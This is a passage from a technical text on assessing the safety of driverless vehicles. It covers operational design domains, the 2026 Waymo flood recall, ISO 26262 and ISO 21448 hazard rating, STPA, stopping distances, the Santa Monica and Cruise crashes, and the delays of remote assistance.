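Averaging sensor readings causes a delay even when the sensors are accurate. Suppose that rain increases steadily from 4 to 12 mm/h in two minutes. The rain passes the sample limit of 7.6 mm/h after 54 seconds, but the one-minute average passes it half a minute later. At 40 km/h, the car travels another 330 metres in that time. A shorter average would react sooner but cause more false exits. The usual solution is to act before the limit is reached. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on monitors that detect an approaching limit and switch the vehicle to a reduced mode while it can still drive safely. The sample's 40 km/h rule is a simple version of this.

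Some developers may prefer to have a remote human take over driving when the vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions its automated system is designed for. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) discusses designs that combine automated and remote driving, so that each covers conditions the other cannot. However, remote driving needs a stable network connection, and gaps in coverage divide the area where it can be used into disconnected parts.

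### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, but nobody was hurt.

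That same day, Waymo modified the domain, which it calls the "approved scope of operation", to exclude further conditions in which a car was more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It used weather-related controls on the service and changes to the cars' maps. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation driverless systems. The cars did not have to go to a workshop, because Waymo owns them all and had already applied the restrictions. But the restrictions were only an interim remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was missing and required an amended report.

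The episode shows that limiting the ODD is a useful safety measure, because an operator can keep the whole fleet away from likely floods within hours, whereas teaching a car to judge floodwater takes months. Waymo also restricted freeway driving because of a separate defect involving construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). Regulators can impose such limits too. California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 17 November, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

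It also shows that an ODD can wrongly imply that a system drives safely in the conditions it covers. Before 20 April, the approved ODD included driving on that road in that weather. If it included flooded roads, the car lacked an ability it needed there. If it excluded them, the car noticed a sign that it was leaving the ODD but failed to respond properly. Loba and colleagues' argument includes a separate claim that leaving the ODD actually triggers a manoeuvre. They had to add this claim to their standard template, and they take its absence as a sign that the template was deficient. A manufacturer could easily make the same omission, since it seems obvious that a car that detects a flood will stop.

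Waymo said the car "may slow but not stop", but gave no cause in its report. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes this to the lack of a rule that would stop the car at water. That explanation fits Waymo's description of the defect but goes further than the filing.

The interim remedy failed within a month. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street. The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert, and that Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on those alerts. Waymo blamed a rapid storm that nobody had predicted, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). By contrast, FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* notes that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the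 San Antonio area on the day of the accident there.

The Atlanta failure follows from the kind of limit Waymo chose. Its new restrictions were based on the risk of meeting a flood, which the company had to infer from weather and location. A forecast can be wrong about a particular street, and a rain limit can be wrong too, because flooding also depends on drains and slopes. The restrictions reduce how often the fleet meets floods, but they do not help a car that meets one anyway. The stuck car shows that they could not replace the ability to stop before floodwater, though it does not prove them useless, since nobody knows how many floods they kept other cars out of.

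Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and its San Antonio service had been closed since late April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio did not reopen to passengers until September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that by then Waymo had changed its weather alerts and given the cars software that was better at detecting floodwater and adjusting the route.

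A storm in San Francisco on 18 November tested the new arrangements. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). This time one car did stop at the water, in one of the few passable lanes of Oak Street, and made the traffic jam worse (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). That is much better than driving into a creek, but it is still a poor way to leave the domain. The next week Waymo paused the service even earlier, ahead of expected rain and unusually high tides (KPRC AM 950, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*, 2026). Passengers then had no robotaxis at all, which is the drawback of a narrow domain.

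### Why a general language model has no real equivalent

Khlaaf's proposal to give language models an ODD is difficult to apply from the first step, which is listing the attributes. Rain and road type affect how hard driving is, and somebody can measure them without knowing what the passenger wants. For a chatbot, the conditions that matter most are often the user's purpose and what the user will do with the answer. A nurse, a novelist or someone in danger may ask about the lethal dose of a painkiller in the same words, and no sensor can detect which of them is asking.

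*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) extends the ODD to testing AI systems in general, using it to set the boundaries within which a system has to work properly. But a company that sells open-ended use does not want such boundaries. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the domain. It adds that the limits set for the whole system may not match the limits of the model's training data. For example, a robotaxi in light rain at sunset may be well inside its ODD but in a scene that its training data hardly covered. For cars, engineers at least have a list of conditions against which to check the data.

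A deployment restricted to one use comes much closer. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters, for example, could limit the tool to the staff of one ward, adult patients, notes in English of up to 5,000 words and drugs on an approved list. Ordinary software can check each of these limits before the model runs. When a case falls outside them, the tool stops and a doctor writes the letter. This takes some time, but stopping is easier for the hospital than for a robotaxi, which can endanger the traffic behind it.

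The restriction is less effective at controlling content. A note may satisfy every limit and still contradict itself about an allergy, and the software has no simple measurement that would detect this. The restriction also depends on the interface, because the model keeps its general abilities. If the hospital adds a chat box, staff can ask about anything and the domain is no longer limited. Fixed input fields prevent most of this. They also produce a steady supply of similar letters, so the hospital can count wrong doses per thousand letters and compare that rate with the rate in letters doctors wrote themselves, which is about as close as a language model gets to a crash rate and a human benchmark.

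## Finding and rating hazards

Once the operational design domain (ODD) is settled, the assessor works out how the vehicle could hurt someone and which hazards need the most work. This usually takes three methods. Hazard analysis and risk assessment, from ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. The SOTIF process in ISO 21448 covers situations that the system can't handle safely even when nothing has malfunctioned. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) traces accidents to the commands and information that pass between software, vehicle and people.

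### Rating malfunctions

The assessor first lists the vehicle's functions and uses guide words to identify how each could go wrong. For braking, "none", "too much", "too late" and "unrequested" give four candidate hazards. The assessor then pairs each hazard with driving situations and rates every pair on three scales. The situation matters because losing the brakes is usually more dangerous on a freeway than in a car park.

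| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple: at least 99% of people avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% of operating time | Normal: 90% to 99% avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium: 1% to 10% | Difficult or impossible: fewer than 90% avoid it |
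| 4 | (no such class) | High: over 10% | (no such class) |

The exposure percentages are guidance, not strict limits. Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in a given situation, such as driving near pedestrians. ISO 26262 deliberately leaves out how often the brakes fail, because the hazard's rating determines how rare that failure has to be.

The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The standard provides a lookup table for this, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that adding the class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. With a lower total, or a zero on any scale, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

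The level sets how strictly engineers must design and test the parts that could cause the hazard. At level D, for instance, random hardware failures should cause the hazard no more than about once in 100 million operating hours. A deadly hazard can still get a low level if the situation is rare or drivers can easily cope with it (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*). If a hazard gets different levels in different situations, the assessor takes the highest and attaches it to a safety goal, such as "the vehicle brakes for people in its path".

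### Two hazards, with and without a driver

Suppose a car approaches a crossing in town at 40 km/h and fails to brake for a pedestrian. The impact could kill the pedestrian, so severity is S3. A city car spends far more than a tenth of its time near pedestrians, so exposure is E4. A supervising driver who is watching the road will usually notice that the car is not slowing and brake, but has little time to do so, which makes a controllability rating of C2 reasonable. The ratings add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C. Without that driver, only the pedestrian can prevent the collision, by jumping out of the way. We can't assume that nine in ten pedestrians would manage that, so controllability becomes C3 and the hazard is rated ASIL D.

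The second hazard is hard braking for no reason on a freeway, with another vehicle close behind. Severity is again S3. If a robotaxi spends 5% of its time in this situation, exposure is E3. A supervising driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, perhaps after a second or two, so the car slows less and the driver behind has more chance to react. That suggests controllability is C2 and the rating is ASIL B. Without a supervisor, the car may brake to a standstill, and only the driver behind can prevent a crash.

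The following driver still counts, because ISO 26262 considers everyone involved, including people outside the vehicle. A developer could keep the C2 rating by showing in tests that at least 90% of following drivers avoid the collision. But many people follow too closely on freeways, so C3 is the safer assumption, which gives ASIL C. A driverless truck that spends its working day on freeways would have exposure E4, which raises the rating to ASIL D.

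| Hazard | S | E | With an attentive driver | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a pedestrian in town | S3 | E4 | C2, ASIL C | C3, ASIL D |
| Unneeded hard braking on a freeway, city robotaxi | S3 | E3 | C2, ASIL B | C3, ASIL C |
| Unneeded hard braking on a freeway, long-distance truck | S3 | E4 | C2, ASIL C | C3, ASIL D |

Removing the driver raises a hazard's rating only if the driver could have helped. Becker and colleagues rated five hazards of a lane-centering system at each level of automation. Four were rated ASIL B with an attentive driver and ASIL D at level 3 and above. The fifth, steering too far, was rated D even with an attentive driver. All five were rated D for a level 2 car whose driver was not paying attention.

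The higher levels also affect older parts of the car. Many driverless vehicles are production cars with an automated driving system added. The engineers who designed their brakes and steering could assume that a driver would compensate for some faults. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes that these parts inherit the stricter requirements, so engineers have to analyse them again.

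If nearly every hazard is rated C3, controllability doesn't help the assessor tell them apart. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two additional measures. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition before a fault becomes dangerous. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. A developer would rate transferability from T0 (seamless fallback) to T3 (no fallback) for each type of fault and set of conditions, then compare the rating claimed at the design stage with the one that tests support. For example, a car designed to pull over onto the shoulder may have to stop in its lane if the shoulder is blocked.

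This is a good way to check a fallback, but it should not lower the ASIL. Under ISO 26262, assessors rate a hazard as if the system's own safety mechanisms did not exist, because the rating determines how good those mechanisms must be. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) blurs this point by defining controllability as what "the driver or system" can do. Under that definition, a developer could get a lower ASIL by citing the system that has failed.

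### Situations that defeat a working system

ISO 21448 uses triggering conditions to find errors such as mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Low sun behind the pedestrian might trigger that error. A metal sign above a road that rises ahead might trigger unneeded braking on a freeway, because the sign's radar reflection seems to come from an obstacle in the lane. A triggering condition causes harm only in combination with a weakness in the system, so the assessor has to look for both.

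ISO 21448 has no integrity levels. As Betschinske and colleagues describe its process, the assessor drops a hazardous behaviour only if people can generally control the result or if it causes no harm. Unneeded braking meets neither condition, so it stays on the list. The search also extends beyond the operational design domain (ODD), which makes sense because vehicles sometimes leave it.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas.

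| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian in plain view in daylight | Area 2: low sun that engineers know can hide a pedestrian from the camera |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd costume that nobody tested but the system recognises | Area 3: a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, if nobody has thought of it |

Engineers aim to shrink area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios). They shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use, then showing that the scenario is now safe. They shrink area 3 by discovering scenarios, which move into area 2 until they are made safe. A thorough search therefore temporarily lengthens the list of known hazards, and an assessor should not hold that against the developer. But discovering a hazard does not by itself make the system safer. Waymo knew about the danger of flooded roads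 from April 2026, and another of its cars still got stuck in Atlanta a month later.

In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the 2019 forerunner of the standard to a generic level 3 highway system. They found 59 possible triggering events in the limits of the technology and 22 in foreseeable misuse, and suggested 126 countermeasures. To prompt ideas, they went through the categories in the American database of fatal crashes. They found, for example, that a system may follow the car in front when lane markings are missing, so it could copy a driver who is swerving. The analysis involved no driving or simulation. The experts they interviewed use road tests to find new kinds of scenario and simulation to vary them. These experts doubted that anyone would ever empty area 3.

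The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough probability that a fleet's next encounter with a triggering condition will be of a new kind. If a fleet has logged 2,000 encounters, including 40 kinds that it met only once, that probability is about 40 in 2,000, or 2%. The estimate assumes that driving conditions stay the same, so it does not apply to a new city. It also omits encounters that nobody noticed.

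An average error rate for learned perception software can hide the conditions in which the software performs badly. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) therefore examines which triggering conditions a performance target applies to. It uses learned lidar detectors and two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and covers only car detection. A detection counts as wrong if there is no car there or if the software misjudges the car's position or size, since the planning software acts on both.

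Each triggering condition should eventually lead to a test. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers combine the condition with an operating situation and add pass/fail criteria.

### Tracing the control loop

Nancy Leveson developed STPA, and the usual guide to it is *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). It starts from the premise that an accident can happen without any part breaking, because the person or machine in control acts on a false assumption. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded for landing. The sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown, and the computer switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air.

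An analyst starts with the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, and then maps who controls what. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that a controller can be a person, a team or a program. A simple map for a robotaxi has three controllers:

- The driving software commands steering, braking and acceleration. Its sensors report how the vehicle and its surroundings respond.
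- A remote assistant answers the software's questions or suggests a path. The assistant sees the scene through video and a map, with some delay.
- The operating company sets the ODD, updates maps and software, and trains the assistants. It gets its information from logs, complaints and crash reports.

*Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four kinds of error that the analyst checks for in each command in this map. The controller can give a command when doing so is dangerous, fail to give one that is needed for safety, give it too early, too late or out of order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The dangerous cases are called unsafe control actions.

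The first unsafe control action for the robotaxi is that the driving software does not command braking while a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing. The perception software may have failed to detect her behind the van, or the prediction software may have overestimated the probability that she would wait. A less obvious cause comes from the other worked example. To prevent unneeded braking on freeways, engineers may have added a filter that allows hard braking only after an object has appeared in several consecutive sensor cycles. The filter works on the freeway, but in town it delays braking for someone who steps out from behind a van.

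The second is that the remote assistant clears the vehicle to go while a school bus is stopped with its signals on. This happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a stopped Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether the vehicle in front of it was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without a crash.

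An analyst would go through the possible causes of such an answer:

- The video may have been late or unclear, or may not have shown the stop arms.
- Another car passed the bus just before the assistant replied, which could suggest that the signals were off.
- The question may have left no room for "I can't tell".
- The software may have let a human answer override its own suspicion that this was a school bus.

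Each possible cause points to a requirement. For instance, the operator could add a third answer, or make the car wait until the bus moves off whenever anyone is unsure. Waiting will sometimes delay traffic unnecessarily, but that matters much less than the risk to a child crossing the road.

### What each method misses

An ISO 26262 analysis starts from malfunctions, so it is likely to miss both the lamp-post error and the answer in Austin. The SOTIF process covers weaknesses in a working system, but it depends on someone imagining a condition or encountering it on the road, and it has no scale for ranking what they find. STPA is a worst-case method, as *RL-STPA* (2026) points out. It does not estimate likelihood, so it lists a cause that might occur once in the life of the fleet alongside one that occurs every week.

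The list can also be very long. Becker and colleagues' lane-centering study used both STPA and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which searches for malfunctions component by component. FMEA produced 53 failure modes and 211 possible faults, while STPA produced 48 unsafe control actions and 1,005 causes. These totals depend on how finely the analysts divide causes, so they don't measure how good each method is. But about 600 of the 1,005 causes were outside disturbances or harmful interactions with other parts of the vehicle, which are easy to overlook when examining components one at a time. Khlaaf likewise argues that FMEA covers only component-level defects and belongs inside a broader analysis.

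Human operators are another reason to use more than one method. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), which covers ships controlled from shore, compares the sources of hazard that each method can address. It finds work that applies STPA to both human operators and SOTIF problems, but none that applies FMEA to SOTIF. It recommends either a broad method such as STPA or a technical method combined with one designed for human factors.

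Assessors can share much of the work between the methods. The 2020 study by Becker and colleagues uses one list of vehicle hazards for both ISO 26262 and SOTIF. A single STPA can then identify the causes of those hazards. Malfunctions go to the ISO 26262 analysis, while technical limits and misuse go to the SOTIF analysis. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) uses STPA to look for triggering conditions, though it calls this only one of many ways to find them. For emergency manoeuvres, *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) formally connects STPA to hazard rating with a function that takes driving contexts and unsafe control actions and returns hazards, losses and measures of risk. With any of these approaches, if STPA reveals a new hazard, the assessor has to go back and rate it.

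### Common mistakes

Assessors often define hazards too narrowly. "Fails to brake for a pedestrian" leaves out braking too late, and an engineer who takes it literally may also overlook a person lying in the road or a wheelchair user whom the software labels as something else. "Does not avoid a person in its path" is better. The list of harms can also be too narrow. If it contains only collisions, the Austin incident hardly counts. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) extends STPA to psychological harm, for example from a manoeuvre that is physically safe but so unusual that it seems threatening. Such harm can affect physical safety as well as comfort, because a frightened passenger might open a door in traffic.

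Exposure is often a guess, and the way an assessor divides up situations can distort it. A city car is near pedestrians for much of the day, which gives E4. It spends far less than 1% of its time near a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van on a rainy night, which gives E2. With S3 and C3, this narrower situation is rated ASIL B instead of D. An assessor who divides all town driving into situations this narrow may never find a hazard above B, although the car faces the same danger. ISO 26262 warns against this. The assessor should rate the wider situation and use the details to look for causes.

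An operator with cars already on the road can also use its logs to measure exposure, such as the share of the time that another vehicle is following one of its cars closely on a freeway. This can change the rating, because unneeded braking by a driverless car is rated ASIL C at 9% exposure and ASIL D at 11%.

When separate teams analyse separate functions, they tend to miss how those functions interact. The lane-centering study by Becker and colleagues includes a case in which the steering software does not account for the stability control, which is already turning the car by braking individual wheels. The car then steers too far, although each function would have behaved correctly on its own. To catch this, someone has to be responsible for analysing the whole vehicle and repeating the analysis when any team changes its part.

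### Learned driving models and AI hazard analysts

Learned driving models make some of these steps harder. *RL-STPA* adapts STPA to software that learned to act by trial and error. The steps of the analysis correspond clearly to parts that engineers designed in a conventional system, but analysts have to reinterpret those steps for a trained network. They can still write down an unsafe control action, such as not braking for a pedestrian, but it is hard to find its cause inside the network.

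A model that accepts instructions in ordinary language adds a source of hazards, because a passenger may ask it to do something dangerous. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends the ISO 26262 analysis to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator. The paper lists five functions, including rejecting dangerous instructions, and considers what could go wrong in nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing. It also records the results of safe instructions, because the car must follow these to reach its destination.

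Hazard analysis takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have also tried using language models for it. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. In each case a vehicle produced drive force that nobody had asked for. The models had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, and rate severity, exposure and controllability.

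The models were good at naming the people at risk, and most scored above 0.9 out of 1. They were much worse at explaining how the malfunction led to danger in the particular scene, where the best score was 0.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best result on integrity levels, scoring 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and each level counts equally. It chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. By comparison, the two engineers who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a third settled the rest. A simple program with fixed rules beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

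Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous kind of error more common, which is rating a hazard QM (no special safety requirements) when it needs such requirements. Among cases that experts had rated ASIL A, B or C, the share that the models rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

However, these results may not apply to driverless vehicles. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts rated it C1 and ASIL B because the driver had room to react, while the model gave C3 and ASIL D. For a driverless car, the model's rating would be the usual one. The benchmark also covers only one type of malfunction, and newer models may do better. For now, it is sensible for models to help explore hazards and write documentation while engineers decide the ratings, much as Wu and colleagues suggest.

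The tools also need a hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards it finds include an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the analysis. An assessor who receives a hazard list from such a tool should therefore ask which model version produced the list, which system description the tool used and which engineer checked the result.

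## Hazards that come from moving a vehicle

Some hazards exist only because the system moves a two-tonne vehicle among people. The vehicle has kinetic energy that must be dissipated when it stops, and it takes up road space that other people need. It also keeps moving while its computer calculates a response or a remote operator decides what to do.

### Stopping distance and energy

In the formula used earlier for the pedestrian crossing, *d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), the braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*), rises with the square of speed. The table assumes half a second of delay and emergency braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road.

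| | 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 65 mph (29.1 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking starts | 3.8 m | 14.5 m |
| Braking distance | 3.6 m | 52.8 m |
| Total stopping distance | 7.4 m | 67.3 m |
| Time to stop | 1.4 s | 4.1 s |
| Added by one more second of delay | 7.6 m | 29.1 m |

At 65 mph the car is travelling almost four times as fast but needs nine times the distance to stop. At that speed, a loaded truck that could brake at only 4 m/s² would need 120 metres, so its sensors have to recognise a stopped car from at least that far away.

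A vehicle of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of ½*mv*², so the same car has nearly 15 times as much at 65 mph as at 17 mph. Braking too late to prevent a collision can still make it much less harmful, so an assessor should look at impact speeds as well as the number of collisions.

### The Santa Monica crash

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph past a queue of oncoming cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the queued cars and ran across the road in front of the Waymo car, which hit her and caused minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked hard and slowed to under 6 mph before the collision (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026).

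At 6 mph the car had about an eighth of the kinetic energy it had at 17 mph. Waymo also claims, based on its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy of a 6 mph impact. The Robot Report notes that this claim is difficult to verify because Waymo has not released a video.

The stopping formula shows roughly what the claim implies. At 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.6 seconds and 3.2 metres. If the car had started braking a tenth of a second later, it would have hit her at about 10 mph. An impact at 14 mph would mean braking about a quarter of a second later, which is a believable difference in reaction time between a computer and an alert person.

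But a careful driver might also have approached more slowly. Under the same assumptions, and ignoring the girl's own movement, a car doing 15 mph with half a second of delay would have stopped about 0.8 metres short of the point of impact. A 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The limit where the car hit her was 25 mph.

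The NTSB's preliminary account of 3 March confirms the speed of 17 mph but gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph figure still comes only from Waymo. NHTSA opened a separate investigation on 28 January to examine whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, and how the company responded after the impact (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Neither agency has published a conclusion.

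### Why a car cannot simply refuse

When its software is uncertain, a robotaxi can't always stop as safely as a chatbot can decline to answer, because it is already in a lane, often with traffic behind it. On a freeway, a driver approaching from behind at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 96 metres to stop.

Every minimal risk condition has its own danger, so the developer has to decide which ones are acceptable for each kind of failure and each kind of place.

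| Response | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | The car has lost its steering or most of its sensors | A rear-end collision, or a blocked ambulance |
| Pull over at once | Steering and perception still work | Hitting someone beside or under the car |
| Drive on slowly to a better place | The fault is minor, or the car is in a junction | The fault gets worse on the way |
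| Stay put and ask remote staff | The car has stopped and the scene is unclear | Nobody answers in time |

The last of these hazards occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but at about 5 p.m. requests began arriving much faster than usual, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service an hour later.

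In a filing to the state commission that regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops had other causes, such as the general gridlock. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars.

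A few of those stops did much more damage than the rest. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo had told the commission of a "small number of instances" of obstruction. That may be accurate, but an assessor who looked only at the share of stops that ended well would overlook harms such as the ambulance delay.

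Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith argues that level 3 may be a more accurate label than level 4 for a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. Comparing the car with a human driver is a useful test. A car that has lost its steering would pass, but the cars in San Francisco were in working order and could have treated the junction as a four-way stop, as they did thousands of times that day.

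In a letter dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) told developers that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", which is also ISO 21448's term for the weaknesses behind SOTIF problems. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, told developers to focus their resources on the problem at once, and said it would schedule meetings to hear their solutions. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off" (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The agency is also planning standards for how such vehicles behave.

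An assessor can turn this demand into measurements, such as how long a firefighter waits for someone to answer the hotline and how long the car then takes to clear the lane. Outsiders can't easily get these figures. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined at a city hearing in March to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### Moving after an impact

Pulling over can be more dangerous than staying stopped in traffic. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled to the right to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to Fortune (2023). She survived with severe injuries.

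The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, as *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the software chose between pulling over and staying still based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It could choose wrongly after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes several failures that came before that choice. The software lost track of the woman after another car hit her, and when it began to pull over, it no longer took into account that the robotaxi had just run over someone. It also failed to detect her under the robotaxi, although her legs were partly in view of one camera.

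After an impact, the software should treat a person who has vanished from its sensors as possibly under the car. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving. On a city street, waiting blocks traffic for a few minutes, which is a minor problem. On a freeway the choice is harder, because another vehicle may hit the stationary car and anyone beneath it.

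In Santa Monica, the Waymo car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had already walked to the side of the road.

Remote staff also need a quick way to report what they see. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* finds that Cruise's remote assistance team seemed to know about the dragging immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer this information to regulators.

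Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that, without new software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a crash would be rare in a small fleet, but Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week in February 2026. At that mileage, the same defect would cause one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

### Remote assistance: delay, queues and lost connections

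Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants as advisers whose suggestions the driving system can reject. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven American companies. Those that gave figures reported average delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, and one reported a worst case of 500. Tesla's remote staff can also take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph.

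With delays this long, remote staff cannot replace a driver who brakes from inside the car. If the video arrives 250 milliseconds late, the person takes one second to react, and the command takes another 250 milliseconds to reach the car, a car moving at 17 mph travels 11 metres before it begins to brake. That is more than the whole stopping distance in the table. At 65 mph, the car travels 44 metres before it begins to brake.

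A delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters when the car has already stopped. But the person takes several seconds to read the scene, and a pedestrian may step off the kerb in that time, so the car has to check its surroundings again before it acts on the advice. All seven companies told Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office doubts this with good reason, because the Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer. The office also suggests that a slow connection or an assistant without an American driving licence may have contributed. But the NTSB says that assistant was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff does not explain the error.

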